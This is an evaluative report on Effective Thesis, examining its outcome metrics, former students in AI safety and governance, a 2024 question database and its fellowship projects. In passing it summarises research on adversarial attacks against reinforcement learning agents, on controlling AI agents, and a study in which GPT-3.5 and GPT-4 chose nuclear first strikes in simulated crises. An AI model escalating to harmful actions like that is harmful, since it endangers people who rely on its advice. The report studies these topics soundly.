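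Some other organisations also measure their outcomes poorly. After its 2026 call for careers projects, Coefficient Giving reported that applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and it was considering a project to set clearer standards. It also made a grant to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in governments.

Effective Thesis now publishes totals: more than 2,000 students supported, more than 500 coached, over 165 expert advisers and over 30 countries reached. These show the size of the programme but not whether anyone changed topic or career. Effective Thesis has not published a definition of "supported". An earlier version of its home page, *Shape the Future Through Impactful Research*, listed more than 2,000 newsletter subscribers and over 750 members of online communities, so the 2,000 students may include people who only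 signed up for emails. In 2022, nearly half of the subscribers to the opportunities newsletter had not clicked a link in several months.

The same earlier page already reported more than 500 students coached, so that total is either a loose minimum or a sign that coaching has slowed. The page also reported influencing over 200 "impactful theses" but gave no criteria. That figure is the closest of these numbers to a measure of outcomes, and the current totals omit it.

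Effective Thesis has changed what it claims about the 30 countries. An older page of success stories said that people had implemented its students' research there. Effective Thesis later wrote that the research had been "disseminated" in more than 30 countries, and the newest version of its website says only that it has reached them.

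## Students who worked on AI safety and governance

About 15% of the people who had applied to Effective Thesis by summer 2021 were interested in AI. By 2026, more than a third of its fellows had projects about AI. Several former students now work in AI safety or policy, but the help they describe is mostly introductions and career advice, and at least two were already interested in the field.

### How much of the work concerns AI

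In 2021, Effective Thesis compared the fields of its 36 best cases with those of its applicants. The main fields were:

| Field | Best cases | 2020 applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global priorities research | 28% | 11% | 7% |
| AI governance/policy | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 11% | 5% | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Improving institutional decision-making | 6% | 6% | 3% |
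| AI safety/governance | 3% | 13% | 9% |

Global priorities research asks which problems deserve the most attention.

Two of the labels cover AI, and a student writing about the regulation of AI companies could fall under either. Students under "AI governance/policy" seem to have done better than average, and students under "AI safety/governance" much worse, but staff didn't explain the difference between the labels. If no student had both labels, AI accounted for 17% of the best cases, 23% of the 2020 applicants and 15% of all applicants. The share of all applicants is the better comparison, because more than half of the best cases had applied before July 2019. By that comparison, AI students became best cases about as often as other students.

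The table can't show whether coaching worked better in AI than in, say, biosecurity, because the sample is small and staff chose the cases. The 17% for AI is six students, and one more or fewer would change it by almost three percentage points. The 8% for biosecurity is three people. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the AI figure would run from about 8% to 32%.

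The following year, Effective Thesis reported noticeably more coaching applicants with a background in computer science, a group that had made up 6% of applicants in 2020. This may reflect more interest in AI, though computer scientists also apply with other subjects in mind.

Effective Thesis' *Finished Theses* gives a rough check on these shares. It lists 29 theses by former coaching students, four of them under "AI safety and policy". A thesis on AI in nuclear command is under "Nuclear", and one on autonomous weapons is under other catastrophic risks. With those two included, six of the 29 theses (21%) are about AI.

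### What became of the students

Stephen Casper is the most prominent of the AI students. While studying statistics at Harvard, he looked for better ways to train one AI agent to make another fail, in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, for example by playing a video game many times. In a two-player game, a researcher can train a second agent solely to make the first one lose.

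Attackers of this kind had usually seen only what happened in the game. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper also let them see the victim's internal state, which he compared to mind reading. He reports that this made the attacks more effective, and that a victim trained against such attackers became more robust. He also tried attackers that built their own model of the victim from the outside, but the results were weak. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman later published a workshop paper under the same title.

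In an interview with Effective Thesis, Casper said that its most valuable help was introducing him to a few people. He asked them if he could come back when the work was further along or send them a proposal for comments. He found this useful because they had a wider range of expertise than a single supervisor. But he was already interested in attacks on neural networks, and he didn't say that Effective Thesis had suggested his topic. He chose it partly because it built on earlier AI safety research, which gave him people to contact. The introductions probably improved the thesis, but there is little evidence that they changed his research direction.

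Casper went on to a doctorate at MIT and a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. According to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, he is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and a writer for the International AI Safety Report. He also mentors newer researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme. His awards include a Hoopes Prize, which Harvard gives for undergraduate work, so his thesis probably won it.

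For an honours thesis at Brown, Tao Burga studied whether people deciding on a nuclear strike would rely too much on advice from an AI, a tendency called automation bias. Burga presented 113 people with five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Everyone saw 25 early-warning indicators, and two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed an AI had written. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

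Among people who had seen only reliable AI advice until then, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI advice and 9.1% of those who had watched the AI make a serious mistake in an earlier crisis. Burga also ran the test on two language models, ten times per condition. Reliable advice raised GPT-3.5's launch rate from zero to 90% and GPT-4's from zero to 40%.

Judging by the percentages for people, only 11 of 35 participants appear to have launched with the reliable advice and 3 of 34 without it, so the numbers are small. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Burga also didn't test the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have trusted any confident adviser as much as they trusted an AI. The third group's result is perhaps the most useful, because it suggests that showing operators a failure in training could make them more careful.

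Burga thanked Effective Thesis for introductions to experts in nuclear security, but credited Herbert Lin, a professor, with the idea of studying trust in AI. It isn't clear whether Effective Thesis introduced Burga to Lin. Burga also had other routes into the field. IAPS's *Tao Burga*, a profile from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that Burga co-led an AI safety group at Brown and helped run a training programme in AI policy. Burga's fellowship at the institute was on compute governance, the oversight of the computing power AI needs. According to IFP's *Tao Burga*, Burga later became a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, where Burga has published on export controls for AI chips since 2025. Neither profile mentions Effective Thesis.

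Jamie Bernardi moved into AI safety after writing a thesis largely unrelated to it. *Bayesian Priors for Physically Motivated Label Smoothing in Segmentation Problems* (Bernardi, 2023) describes a project to make medical diagnoses more accurate and easier to interpret. Software that outlines a tumour in a scan usually learns from images in which someone has marked every pixel as inside or outside. Label smoothing replaces those certain labels with probabilities, so the software can learn to make less confident predictions where an edge is blurred.

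Even while working on it, Bernardi didn't think the project would add much to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But it taught Bernardi a lot about machine learning and helped with the next move in the field. By 2023, after two years as a machine learning engineer, Bernardi was co-founding a nonprofit and developing a course on AI safety. Bernardi doesn't mention any help from Effective Thesis in the note. If the thesis mattered to Bernardi's career, it was mainly because of the skills Bernardi learned, which supports Effective Thesis's advice to younger students better than its theory of change.

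Brandon Perry's thesis at Indiana University, *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, was much closer to AI policy. Perry examined a group of government experts that the United Nations had set up on information security, and asked what its difficulties implied for cooperation on AI. The thesis proposed a committee to coordinate non-binding rules, mainly because this system would be flexible and could establish norms for later agreements. According to Perry, the thesis and its presentation helped Perry get a job in operations and administration at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. Perry didn't say what Effective Thesis had contributed.

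The clearest example of a coach making a difference is an unnamed student in Effective Thesis's 2022 evaluation. The student was taking a master's degree in mathematical logic and computer science and was already interested in alignment before the coaching. A coach suggested the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety research, and the student applied and got in. The student estimated an 80% chance that they would not have had the same help with research opportunities without Effective Thesis. They also said that Effective Thesis had encouraged them to pursue alignment by showing them how supportive its community was.

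Effective Thesis chose which of these stories to publish, so the stories can't show how often its AI students go on to work in the field.

### The 2024 database of questions

In August 2024, Effective Thesis compiled a prototype database of AI safety research questions. Each entry gave a question, the researcher or organisation it came from and often a short description. Students could take up a question by sending an email or joining a Slack group. Effective Thesis offered a certificate and said funding was "possibly" available.

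The name is a little misleading, because the first 33 questions are all on AI governance. Some would make good thesis topics. One, from Lewis Hammond, is which developer should be liable when several AI systems cause harm together and nobody can trace it to a single system. Another is whether Californian laws on AI spread to other states, as the state's rules on car emissions did. An economics student like Lena could have taken a question from Anton Korinek and two colleagues about how one application, such as warehouse robots, affects workers and inequality once the labour market has adjusted.

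Other questions are far too broad. Thirteen come from a paper on regulating the most advanced AI models, usually with no description beyond an instruction to read the paper. One is how dangerous such models will become and how soon, which a master's student could hardly answer in six months. Yet the database gives all 33 questions the same range of levels, from undergraduate to PhD. Overly broad topics were also a problem with the 2017 list, and a student using the database without an adviser would probably have had the same trouble. It isn't clear whether anyone has finished a thesis on one of the questions.

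### AI projects in the fellowships

The fellowship that opened in 2025 added mentors and offered fewer projects to choose from. Effective Thesis advertised six projects, three of them on AI: how to coordinate on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, the geopolitics of AI governance, and the regulation of semiconductors. Students would develop a project into their final-year thesis. Effective Thesis listed the mentors' institutions as the Institute for Progress, where Burga works, Uppsala University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

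Effective Thesis' *Fellowship* lists 45 fellows in 2026, and 16 of their projects concern AI, judging by the titles. Three are on compute governance, including one on a market in permits for computing power that would account for risk. Three are on the economic effects of AI and two are on AI and animals. The other eight include a tracker for a code of practice on advanced AI and a study of how advice from language models affects people's decisions.

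Only two of the 16 projects are clearly technical safety research. One studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to them. The other is about controlling AI agents that work through ordinary computer screens. Excluding the economics projects and others only loosely connected to safety or governance leaves about ten.

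Even the wider count, 36% of fellows, is much higher than AI's 15% share of applicants up to 2021. AI has probably become a bigger part of the work, but the two figures measure different things. Applicants named their own interests, whereas fellows choose from the projects mentors offer. The 2017 topic list similarly depended on who had supplied topics.

The nuclear project at Uppsala is the best documented publicly. Uppsala University's *International AI Governance* describes a working group led by Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research. The group studies how AI affects the risk of nuclear war, what AI governance can learn from arms control, and whether AI could help countries verify disarmament. Three Effective Thesis fellows, Conrad Kunadu, Younes Kenbib and Joseph Getto, are also fellows of the group. Getto's project tests whether the language of a prompt changes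 how far AI models escalate in a simulated nuclear crisis, which is close to what Burga studied. Kunadu and Kenbib work on nuclear deterrence and past arms control agreements, so neither is among the 16, although the group wants to apply such history to AI. Both are already doctoral candidates in international relations, and the fellowship may have mattered to them mainly as a way to work with Hatz.

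A fellow works roughly 70 to 130 hours over the whole programme. Eleven students who reported their hours to Effective Thesis before the 2021 evaluation had spent an average of about 600 hours on a thesis. A fellowship therefore covers only part of the work on a typical thesis, though some fellows have continued with their mentors for more than six months. In October 2025, Effective Thesis' *Key Services* required the project to be a final-year thesis. Fellows can now produce an independent project instead, so recent graduates can also take part.

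The other services also cover AI. In autumn 2025 a volunteer led an Accelerator group on AI safety in Southeast Asia, and the advisers for one-to-one calls included Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher at MIRI. Effective Thesis's home page features AI safety as one of four research areas.

### The AI share of the grant

No public source shows that Open Philanthropy restricted its support for Effective Thesis to AI work or gave it because of that work. The share of the grant that supported AI work is unknown. The share of fellows with AI projects would be a poor estimate of it, because the money presumably goes mainly to staff who work on every subject.

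Open Philanthropy also funded some students directly. Effective Thesis reported in 2022 that one person had won Open Philanthropy's early-career funding for work on the long-term future after finding the scheme in Effective Thesis's funding database, and that a newsletter reader had received early-career funding from Open Philanthropy for a master's degree. Effective Thesis did not say whether either student worked on AI.
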